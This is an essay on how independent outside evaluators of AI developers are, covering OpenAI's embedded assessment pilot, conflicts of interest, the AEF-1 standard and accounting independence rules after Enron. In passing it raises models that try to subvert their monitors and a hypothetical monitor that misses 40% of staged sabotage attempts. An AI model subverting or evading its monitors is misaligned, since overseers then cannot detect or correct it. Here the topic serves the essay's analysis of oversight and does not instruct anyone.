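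(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.)

OpenAI chose all four. Mowshowitz criticises the pilot at length but thinks they are credible partners, so OpenAI was not looking for the most lenient examiner. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check people before giving them access to unreleased models. But OpenAI could use the same check to keep out an evaluator with a reputation for being difficult, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a rejection was legitimate.

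The engagements are short. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and Apollo has six people for four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it for the second. This is a clear example of retention power, although it may not influence Transluce at all.

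OpenAI also set the boundaries of each task. Within the chosen training run, METR can decide what to look for and change its searches as it learns. That freedom is valuable, and the largest run is a sensible place to use it, but a clean result would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. If one run in ten produces a model that tries to subvert its monitors, an assessor that examines a single run chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking one without the problem, however good its methods are.

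Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article also reports that Apollo thinks the terms fall short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo criticised its host publicly in the middle of the engagement, which is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't captured it. A harsh report would be stronger evidence, because Apollo can complain about access without finding fault with OpenAI's models.

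Dividing the work among specialists also creates gaps. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company expects several assessors to examine different parts of these cases, according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce skills. But four separate opinions do not add up to an assessment of the whole company, and none of the four November tasks covers how well OpenAI guards its model weights.

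Employees can talk to one another, but outside auditors may need the company's permission to talk to them. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer who thinks a monitor is useless may well tell an evaluator in private, but is less likely to if the company joins the conversation.

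OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important to the safety claims under examination. Her description may be accurate, and the pilot goes well beyond testing a final model shortly before its release, but it still isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He read the omission as a retreat from that stronger promise.

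### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts also counted the assessor's own work, and the terms of the agreement itself, as OpenAI's confidential information. As written, these terms would have barred an assessor who objected to a deletion from telling the public about it without permission.

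In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that companies should let outsiders publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

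The companies worried that evaluators who had worked inside one company might carry its trade secrets to a rival. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Reuters attributed this account to two unnamed people, so it deserves some caution, but the terms OpenAI announced a month later fit it fairly well.

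The worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but it is hard to separate from the wish to avoid embarrassment, because the same facts can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, a description of how OpenAI rewards its models during training could help a competitor and also be the evidence that the training encourages deception. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

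The November terms let OpenAI withhold evidence but let assessors say that it has done so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then describe how the redaction affects its conclusions.

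Suppose Apollo finds that one of OpenAI's monitors misses 40% of staged sabotage attempts. OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the figure and the description of the monitor, since both might help an attacker. The public report then says that Apollo found a serious weakness in monitoring but could not publish the evidence. Readers might not have learned even that much under the 2025 terms. But they can't judge how serious the weakness is or compare the result with another company's, and OpenAI can say that it disagrees with an assessment nobody else can check.

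An extra restriction applies to information from conversations, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence, such as the monitor's logs, before it can publish this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that engineers can be mistaken and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip. How much harm it does depends on how many records Apollo can check for itself. If the October logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo would need OpenAI either to confirm the engineer's account or to grant access to the logs.

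Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but accepted a blunter restriction, a ban on publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one such model, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. This protects secrets about unreleased products while still informing people with authority of any problems. But the public cannot test these models and will have to rely on the committee to act on the findings.

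Transluce takes a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the foundation's board, so no step takes the dispute to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation. Transluce's only other option is to go public, and it has promised to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

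OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and time for responsible disclosure. In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before telling everyone else. In AI, the delay would keep attackers from using a report as instructions. It can also make the report much less embarrassing for the company, because a serious flaw may be fixed by the time the report is published. A good report would therefore say when the flaw was found and when it was fixed.

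A cooling-off period protects OpenAI's secrets if it stops an evaluator from going straight to a rival company, and the independence of the report if it stops the evaluator from taking a job at OpenAI. The rule that Reuters describes, against working inside two companies at once, protects secrets. A side effect is that a small organisation whose few specialists are working at one company has fewer other companies to turn to if that relationship sours.

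Company approval of disclosures extends beyond OpenAI and this pilot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies probably would have shown METR much less if they had not been promised this approval. But readers of the public version cannot tell which facts the companies withheld.

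Anthropic's practice is harder to judge. It was the first to pledge employee-level access, and Amodei's statement on publication was the more explicit of the two, yet Reuters found that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was negotiating for control. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. A report that leads people to call for new regulation is hardly promotional, which counts in favour of both METR and Anthropic. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its AI speeds up its research.

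Companies have even more control when no outside evaluator is involved. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An assessor's right to describe the limits of its work is useful, but it covers only what the company has invited the assessor to examine.

### Payment in kind

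Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. This is payment in kind, meaning something of value other than money, and it is common. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised use of its models, for instance through credits. Some assessors declined, "depending on their organizational philosophy". OpenAI added that no payment depended on the results. That avoids a flaw of the old market for credit ratings, in which an agency usually earned its fee only if it issued the rating, but it doesn't govern whom OpenAI invites next time.

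Benefits in kind can make fee dependence look lower than it is. Suppose an evaluator raises $5 million a year from charities, takes no cash from developers, and receives computing credits worth $2 million from one of them. Its fee dependence is zero if only cash is counted, but the developer supplies $2 million of its $7 million in total resources, or 29%.

What the evaluator can do with a benefit also matters. Computing power that Transluce can use only to test OpenAI's models makes the assessment possible but doesn't enrich Transluce. General credits, which an evaluator could spend on its own research, are closer to a fee. Access to an unreleased model is different because only its developer can supply it. A charity could replace $2 million of credits with cash, but it couldn't give METR access to OpenAI's largest training run.

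Apollo Research has funded itself through philanthropy and work for governments and companies. In its first year, it had a contract with the UK's AI Safety Institute and did testing and consulting for AI companies (Apollo Research, 2024). By December 2024, it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting others with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo said in the same update that it was still seeking recurring commitments of at least $1 million from philanthropists and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. An organisation in that position would have a reason to accept company money, even if it preferred not to depend on it.

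AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, publishes a list of its donors. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. This limits any one donor's leverage, though losing a donor who gave, for example, 40% could still do a lot of damage. Five companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, have offered it credits for using their models. These ties matter less for now than they would for a working auditor, because AVERI is mainly a think tank, with plans for a few pilot audits.

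Under METR's written policy, staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test approvingly and argues that the whole field fails it.

Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has mapped the field's funding, focuses on charitable funding more than on fees. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn support organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" examined BP and Shell with money from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". On this view, putting a non-profit between the company and the evaluator does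 not remove the conflict.

The comparison shows why outsiders might be suspicious, but it is less useful for predicting which way the evaluators will lean. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want a gentle report on Anthropic or a damning one on OpenAI, or might want neither if they give money because they think AI is dangerous. Evaluators who depend on donors worried about catastrophe may have a reason to find danger. Bak-Coleman's map shows that the ties exist but does not measure their effect on any finding. Griffin and Tang compared the credit ratings that an agency's own evidence supported with the ratings it finally reported. No study has done this for AI evaluators, and none can as long as companies and evaluators settle the wording of findings in private.

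### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, proposed conditions for evaluators' independence in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The letter appeared eleven days before the White House accord and supplies some of the definition of independence that the accord lacks. Under the proposal, AI companies would not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Companies would also embed several organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

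The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Two of its requirements directly concern independence: the company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. AEF-1 therefore handles most ties short of control through disclosure. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

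After Bak-Coleman's first post, some people involved in the project referred him to the AEF-1 standard. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard ignored a large literature on conflicts of interest and was full of loopholes.

His best objection is that the checklist asks only whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Academic journals usually look back over a period of years. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered OpenAI, but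 its checklist omitted that a contributor had recently worked at the company.

METR has a fair defense in the first case, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. The general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts plainly covers a pending job offer, even though the specific question does not. Readers of the whole report could therefore learn about the talks, but anyone who read only the checklist would get the wrong impression. The omission in the second case is harder to excuse. Adding "or in the past four years, or has discussed future employment with" to the question would fix most of this. Someone negotiating a salary with the company under examination should probably leave the team, since disclosure alone may not be enough.

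The text mostly supports Bak-Coleman's point about competitors. The ban on control applies only to the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic while Anthropic controlled an evaluator of OpenAI, without breaking that rule. A separate provision requires disclosure if a competitor owns shares in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let someone tied to the maker of a competing product discuss treatment guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations.

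AEF-1 addresses shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant, so his objection about families is narrower than its title, which refers to the standard's "soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". His example is a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluation organisation and then evaluates the company, where she still works. No question on the checklist would catch this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should catch it if the evaluator takes that duty seriously, but people with conflicts often fail to see them as relevant, which is the reason for asking specific questions.

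Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard doesn't require anyone to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. Publishing donors' names, the usual remedy, only partly solves this. Readers can look up the names on AVERI's published list, but the list doesn't include what each donor owns. Asking every small donor for a list of investments would be intrusive and nearly useless, but it would be manageable to ask anyone who provides more than, say, 10% of an evaluator's budget whether they have a large holding in a company it evaluates.

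Disclosure checklists can do little about evaluators' interest in future access, because readers already know that nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back. The reporting rights in OpenAI's pilot may help a little more. If Transluce publishes a critical report and OpenAI then drops the assessment planned for 2027, people will notice and ask why. They are less likely to notice if OpenAI goes ahead but grants somewhat less access than it otherwise would have. The company also controls evaluators' resources and how much their findings influence decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if access, resources or influence is lacking.

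AVERI staff helped to write AEF-1, and Brundage called it a great start but only an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when companies should give auditors information about training. He in effect concedes Bak-Coleman's general point, but how serious the individual gaps are remains open. It is odd that they remain, since most could be closed with a sentence or two.

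### Goodfire, an assessor with a rival's money

Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its assessors in November 2026, is a real test case for these rules. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, when the startup raised $50 million. According to Mowshowitz, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

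If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but the rule against control would not bar its work for OpenAI, because Anthropic isn't the company being examined. The public announcements show that Anthropic invested in Goodfire and that Goodfire is working for OpenAI, but they do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small shareholder with no board seat usually has little power over a company's daily work.

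Anthropic also has conflicting interests. As OpenAI's competitor, it might benefit from a damning report. As a shareholder in Goodfire, it would gain if OpenAI were pleased enough to make a better offer for the company. At a price of $5 billion, each 1% of Goodfire would be worth $50 million. Goodfire's founders and staff presumably own far more of it than Anthropic does, so the possibility of a sale seems a larger conflict than Anthropic's investment. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it could still accept a later offer.

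Goodfire's main task is to help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. It will publish some of what it learns during the collaboration. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, perhaps more useful than anything the other three produce. But if Goodfire recommends a change to how OpenAI trains a model and later reports on whether that model is safe, it will be judging its own advice, which is a self-review threat. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by calling Goodfire a consultant and having someone else assess that model.

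## What auditor independence rules forbid, and how they would apply to AI auditors

Goodfire may end up judging its own advice at OpenAI, which an American accounting firm could not do for a company it audits. After the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred accounting firms from most consulting for companies they audit, but companies still paid for their own audits.

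### Why company-paid audit survived Enron

Enron was the seventh-largest company in the United States by market value, and its bankruptcy in 2001 was the largest in US history at the time. It had allegedly overstated the value of its assets and hidden debts in separate entities that it owned. Its auditor, Andersen, approved the accounts. According to *Auditor Independence*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Andersen expected its total fees from Enron to grow to about $100 million a year.

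Andersen proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, which would have cut Enron's income that year from $105 million to $54 million, according to *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO. Enron refused, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. The fees Enron paid Andersen are an obvious explanation, but the courts never settled the matter. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's criminal conviction in 2005 without considering whether the firm's conflicts of interest had affected the audit.

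Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, tried for years to stop auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. In November 2000 he had to settle for a partial ban and a rule that companies disclose what they pay their auditors (Romano 2005, *Quack Corporate Governance*). Even after Enron, reform seemed to stall until a second scandal broke at the telecoms company WorldCom in late June 2002. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July (Congressional Research Service, *Corporate Accountability*).

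That left about a month, and Romano describes the result as emergency legislation. Congress used existing ideas, including bans on two services that Levitt had tried and failed to prohibit. A new way of paying auditors would have required somebody to choose and pay them for thousands of companies, and no such plan was ready. This is probably much of why company-paid audit survived.

The Act, the U.S. Congress' *107th Congress Public Law 204*, made four changes that matter here:

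- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles its disputes with management. The auditor must also tell the committee about corrections that management declined to make, a rule that would have put the $51 million in front of Enron's directors.
- Auditors may not sell their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, legal services, the design of financial information systems or several other services. The committee must approve anything else in advance, such as tax advice.
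- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the year before the new audit began.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms. Those with more than 100 public clients get an inspection every year, and the rest at least every three years.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, through a levy on public companies in proportion to their market value. These companies have no say in who inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors.

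The new rules reduced auditors' reliance on fees for non-audit work more than their need to keep clients. Non-audit work made up 52% of the fees Enron paid Andersen, compared with 18% of the fees American public companies paid their auditors in 2021. But auditors still had reason to keep clients happy. In 2014, partners at the accounting firm PwC gave an auditor in Silicon Valley written advice on how to win promotion. The advice, which the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) obtained, included the line "Build the relationships where the client would never want to leave PwC."

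### The working rules

The SEC (2021) sets out its requirements in Rule 2-01. The general standard is that an auditor isn't independent if it can't exercise objective and impartial judgment on everything in the engagement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it can't. In applying the standard, the SEC looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

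1. It gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest.
2. It puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work.
3. It has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee.
4. It makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The SEC bars an audit firm, the people who work on the audit and their immediate families from owning even one share in the client. The client may not invest in the auditor or agree to do so. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, this rule would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, though not OpenAI. The SEC also forbids contingent fees, which depend on the result of the work, as the rating agencies' fees usually did.

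The rule also requires firms that audit more than 500 public companies to have a policy under which staff promptly report any job negotiations with a client. The firm must immediately take anyone who does so off the audit and review their work on it so far. Under such a policy, METR would have had to replace the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic.

Rule 2-01 sets no limit on the share of an audit firm's income that one client may provide, even though fees are the largest financial tie between them. Yet a firm can lose its independence if one of its accountants owes a client bank more than $10,000 on a credit card. Heavy dependence on one client's fees would have to fall under the rule's general standard.

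The international code of ethics for accountants restricts how much a firm can rely on fees from one audit client. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the board that writes the code, acknowledges that a fee negotiated with and paid by the client creates a self-interest threat in itself, but it concentrates on large fees. If a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must resign unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the work. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and the remedy is an outside review. These provisions took effect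 in December 2022, according to IESBA's *Strengthening International Independence Standards*.

The European Union's 2014 audit regulation also caps the fees for any other services an auditor may still sell to a public-interest client. After three years of such sales, those fees may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the same three years. A firm that charges $1 million a year for the audit could then sell the client up to $700,000 of other services.

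Andersen's fees from Enron would have broken the European cap, since its non-audit fees came to 108% of its audit fee. But the total of $52 million was far below the 15% limit, because Andersen earned billions and would have reached the limit only if its income had been about $347 million or less. The dependence was at the level of the partner in charge of the account, David Duncan, whose career rested largely on Enron. IESBA recognises that one partner or office can depend too heavily on a client, but it sets no numerical limit for this and suggests remedies such as not tying the partner's pay to the client's fees.

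### Whether the rules improve audits

The evidence for these rules is weaker than their popularity suggests. Romano collected sixteen studies of audit committees and found that ten showed no benefit from making every member independent. One had inconsistent results, and she considers three of the five favourable ones unreliable. A few studies found that a director with financial expertise helped more than complete independence, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to appoint experts. If the same is true in AI, the independent board committees that the White House accord calls for will need some members who can understand a technical report.

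The evidence on consulting fees is similar. *Quack Corporate Governance Round II* (2011) concludes that, on balance, the evidence shows consulting did not degrade audit quality, and Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando also read their findings as evidence against the ban on consulting. Later research has not clearly shown harm to audits, though investors tend to trust accounts less when the auditor earns large fees for other work. The legal scholars Prentice and Spence dispute Romano's view that the research failed to support the Act.

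Studies of this kind could easily miss rare disasters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies would publish seriously wrong accounts in any case, and consulting fees raise that number to 55. Chance alone moves the count by about 7 either way, so a researcher would probably find no effect, even if one of the five extra cases was as serious as Enron.

The studies are also weak evidence about auditors that depend extremely heavily on one client. Four large firms audit 88% of the biggest American public companies, and no client provides close to half of any of these firms' income. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings, where Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business.

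*Auditor Independence*, a summary of research on the ban by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, reports that independence improves the quality of reported earnings, perhaps only slightly, and that there is little evidence that one company's choice of auditor affects anyone outside it. It argues that if a compromised audit harms the company's own investors, they can decide for themselves whether one firm should do both jobs. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI. If an auditor wrongly approves safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer, so its shareholders can't make the choice for them.

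### An AI auditor with three clients

Suppose a firm of twenty evaluators earns $10 million a year from three listed AI developers. Developer A pays $4.5 million, of which $2.5 million is for audits and $2 million is for software that the firm runs to monitor A's models for misuse. B pays $3 million and C pays $2.5 million, both for audits only. Three of the evaluators used to work at A. One of them left A in March, still owns shares in it and is now on the team auditing it. All fees are fixed in advance.

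| Rule | The firm's position | Result | Simplest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contingent fees (SEC) | Fixed fees | Passes | None needed |
| No shares in a client (SEC) | An evaluator on A's audit owns shares in A | Fails | She sells them or leaves the audit |
| Former client staff stay off audits of the period when they worked there (SEC) | She is auditing the year in which she left | Fails | Move her to B or C this year |
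| No ongoing monitoring for an audit client (SEC) | The firm runs A's monitoring | Fails | Give up $2 million a year |
| Other services at most 70% of audit fees (EU) | 80% at A | Fails after three years | Sell A at most $1.75 million |
| At most 15% of income from one client (IESBA) | 45%, 30% and 25% | All three are over | Outside reviews, then resignation after five years |

The staffing rules are the least burdensome. The firm can keep all three former employees and move one of them for a year. It's harder to say when she could return, because financial accounts cover a fixed year, while a model that A releases in 2027 may rely on safeguards she designed in 2025. A sensible rule for AI would bar people from auditing systems they helped build, however long ago they left. Selling the shares may also be difficult if a developer is still private, since its former employees often can't find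 a buyer quickly.

Giving up the software cuts the firm's total income by a fifth, to $8 million, and makes its fee dependence worse in one respect. B's share rises from 30% to 37.5% without B paying more, and A and C are each at 31%. All three now exceed the 30% threshold for clients outside the public-interest category, which only A exceeded before the change.

A firm with only three clients cannot keep each of them under 15% of its income, because at least one must provide a third or more. It would need at least seven clients of similar size, and only five of the companies that signed the White House accord mainly develop AI models. To bring B's $3 million under the limit, the firm would need $12 million a year from new clients. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the firm would need another twenty to forty audits a year, mostly at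 companies well behind the leaders.

Outside reviews would be cheaper. At $200,000 each, reviews for all three clients would cost the firm $600,000 a year. But the reviewer would need similar skills and, because the field is so small, would probably be a competitor hoping to audit the same developers. It might be harsh in order to win the client, or lenient in the hope that the firm would return the favour. Even with reviews, the firm would have to resign after the fifth year unless a regulator accepted that nobody else could do the job.

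A 15% limit would therefore favour large accounting and testing companies, for which a $3 million AI client is a tiny part of the business. Such a firm could lose the client without much financial harm, which is an advantage. But its AI practice might consist of one partner and a dozen specialists who work almost entirely for that client. They would be independent only on paper, as Andersen was of Enron. A useful limit for AI would also have to cover each client's share of the income of the team doing the work.

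### Rules for a small field

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid depending on any single client for a material share of revenue, but they don't set a specific limit. They suspect that the usual limit of 10% or 15% may be too low when there are so few leading developers. They would strictly separate auditing from consulting and forbid payment that depends on results, though they note that fixed fees alone don't remove the pressure to keep a client. They also want standard terms of engagement instead of privately negotiated contracts, to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

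Their rule on shares is looser than the SEC's. The lead auditor may not own a direct stake in the company, but other members of the team may if they disclose it. Excluding everyone who holds shares could leave too few qualified people. But disclosure doesn't change the interests of an evaluator who owns $2 million of stock in the developer whose model she is testing. It would be safer to give her only tests that a colleague without shares can rerun.

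The paper proposes a similar compromise for people who have recently left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work, and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

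The independence requirements become stricter as the level of assurance rises. At the lowest of four levels, the auditor spends a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company tells it and makes ordinary disclosures of conflicts. The second level takes months and adds cooling-off periods and more varied sources of revenue. The third is the first to require that the money come from someone other than the audited company, and Brundage and colleagues consider that level very difficult to reach today. Auditors at the lowest level would therefore rely most on the company's word and have the least protection from its influence.

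Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to follow these rules, so the exceptions deserve close scrutiny. But experts are scarce, and very strict rules could backfire. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. If independence rules disqualified most of the field, a developer could truthfully report that it had found no qualified evaluator.

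Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. In early December, OpenAI was still choosing its own assessors.

### Rules without a regulator

Accountants' independence rules are backed by strong enforcement powers. Audit firms must keep their working papers for seven years, and the PCAOB can demand to see them. It can also bar a firm from auditing public companies, and the Act allowed fines of up to $15 million for deliberate or reckless violations. An executive who misleads an auditor in order to falsify the accounts breaks the law. The United States has nothing comparable for AI auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, though her own company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain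 from a rule requiring accreditation.

Accountants also share standards for the accounts themselves. Andersen could calculate that Enron's errors came to $51 million because accounting principles determined what Enron should have reported. No equivalent standard determines how many sabotage attempts a monitor must catch before a developer can call it adequate. An auditor that owns no shares in the developer, does no consulting for it and has fifty clients could still please it by choosing an easy test, without breaking any independence rule.

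History mostly supports the view that independence rules need a regulator. Before 2002 the accounting profession enforced its own independence rules almost entirely by itself, and Andersen audited Enron under that system. Public oversight has not ended the violations. In 2019 the SEC alleged that PwC had broken the rules in nineteen engagements for fifteen companies. The same year, KPMG admitted that senior staff had obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so they evidently took the inspections seriously.

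Courts can give legal force to standards that a profession writes for itself. *Auditor Independence* reviews the federal court decisions on the subject since Sarbanes-Oxley and finds that judges relied almost exclusively on the accounting profession's own standards and on earlier cases, rather than on SEC or PCAOB rules. If someone harmed by an AI system sued its auditor, a court might turn to the evaluators' standard, AEF-1, to decide what a careful auditor would have done. The gaps in that standard would then matter much more than they do now.

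AI developers and auditors could adopt several of the accounting rules by contract, without a new law. They could forbid contingent fees and shareholdings in the client, take anyone who is discussing a job with the client off the audit, and publish each client's share of the auditor's income. Outsiders could check some of this from a public register. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and an auditor and a developer that have grown too close have little reason to do so.

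## Whether replacing auditors on a schedule helps

American independence rules let an accounting firm audit the same company for decades. In 2003, America's thousand largest companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 22 years, and about a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Mandatory rotation would require companies to change auditors on a schedule.

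Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit but lets the firm keep the client, while firm rotation replaces the whole firm. The United States requires only partner rotation, with the lead and reviewing partners stepping down after five consecutive years. The European Union requires both for listed companies, banks and other public-interest entities. Under the EU regulation, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, the main partners must leave after seven years and stay off the company's audit for at least three. The company must change firms after ten years and can't rehire the old firm for four.

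The ten-year limit has exceptions. A member state may let a company keep its auditor for 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or for 24 if it appoints a second firm to share the audit. In exceptional cases, a regulator can add two more years, so one firm could stay for 26 years, longer than the American average in 2003.

### What a fixed end changes

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client that would replace it for reporting a serious error. If the firm could otherwise expect to keep the client for another 20 years, reporting one would cost it $20 million. Under a ten-year limit, reporting one would cost $9 million at the end of the first year, $5 million at the end of the fifth and nothing at the end of the tenth. Rotating firms therefore reduces the pressure to stay silent throughout the term but removes it only at the end. Rotating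 only the lead partner doesn't change how much the firm would lose, although it stops one person from growing too close to the client.

A successor may also expose the old firm's mistakes. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, quote an argument about Enron from a 2011 paper by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. According to that argument, Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron if it had known in 1996 that a rival would take over the audit in 1997. Andersen would at least have had to wonder what the rival would think of the accounts it had approved.

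The main drawback of rotation is that a new auditor knows the company least in its first years. About 79% of the larger audit firms and big companies in GAO's survey thought that changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit during that time. Audits might also suffer near the end of the term, since 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as it approached. Both groups had reasons to dislike rotation, because the firms would lose clients and the companies would have to keep training new auditors, but it is plausible that new auditors miss things.

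### Why America and Europe chose differently

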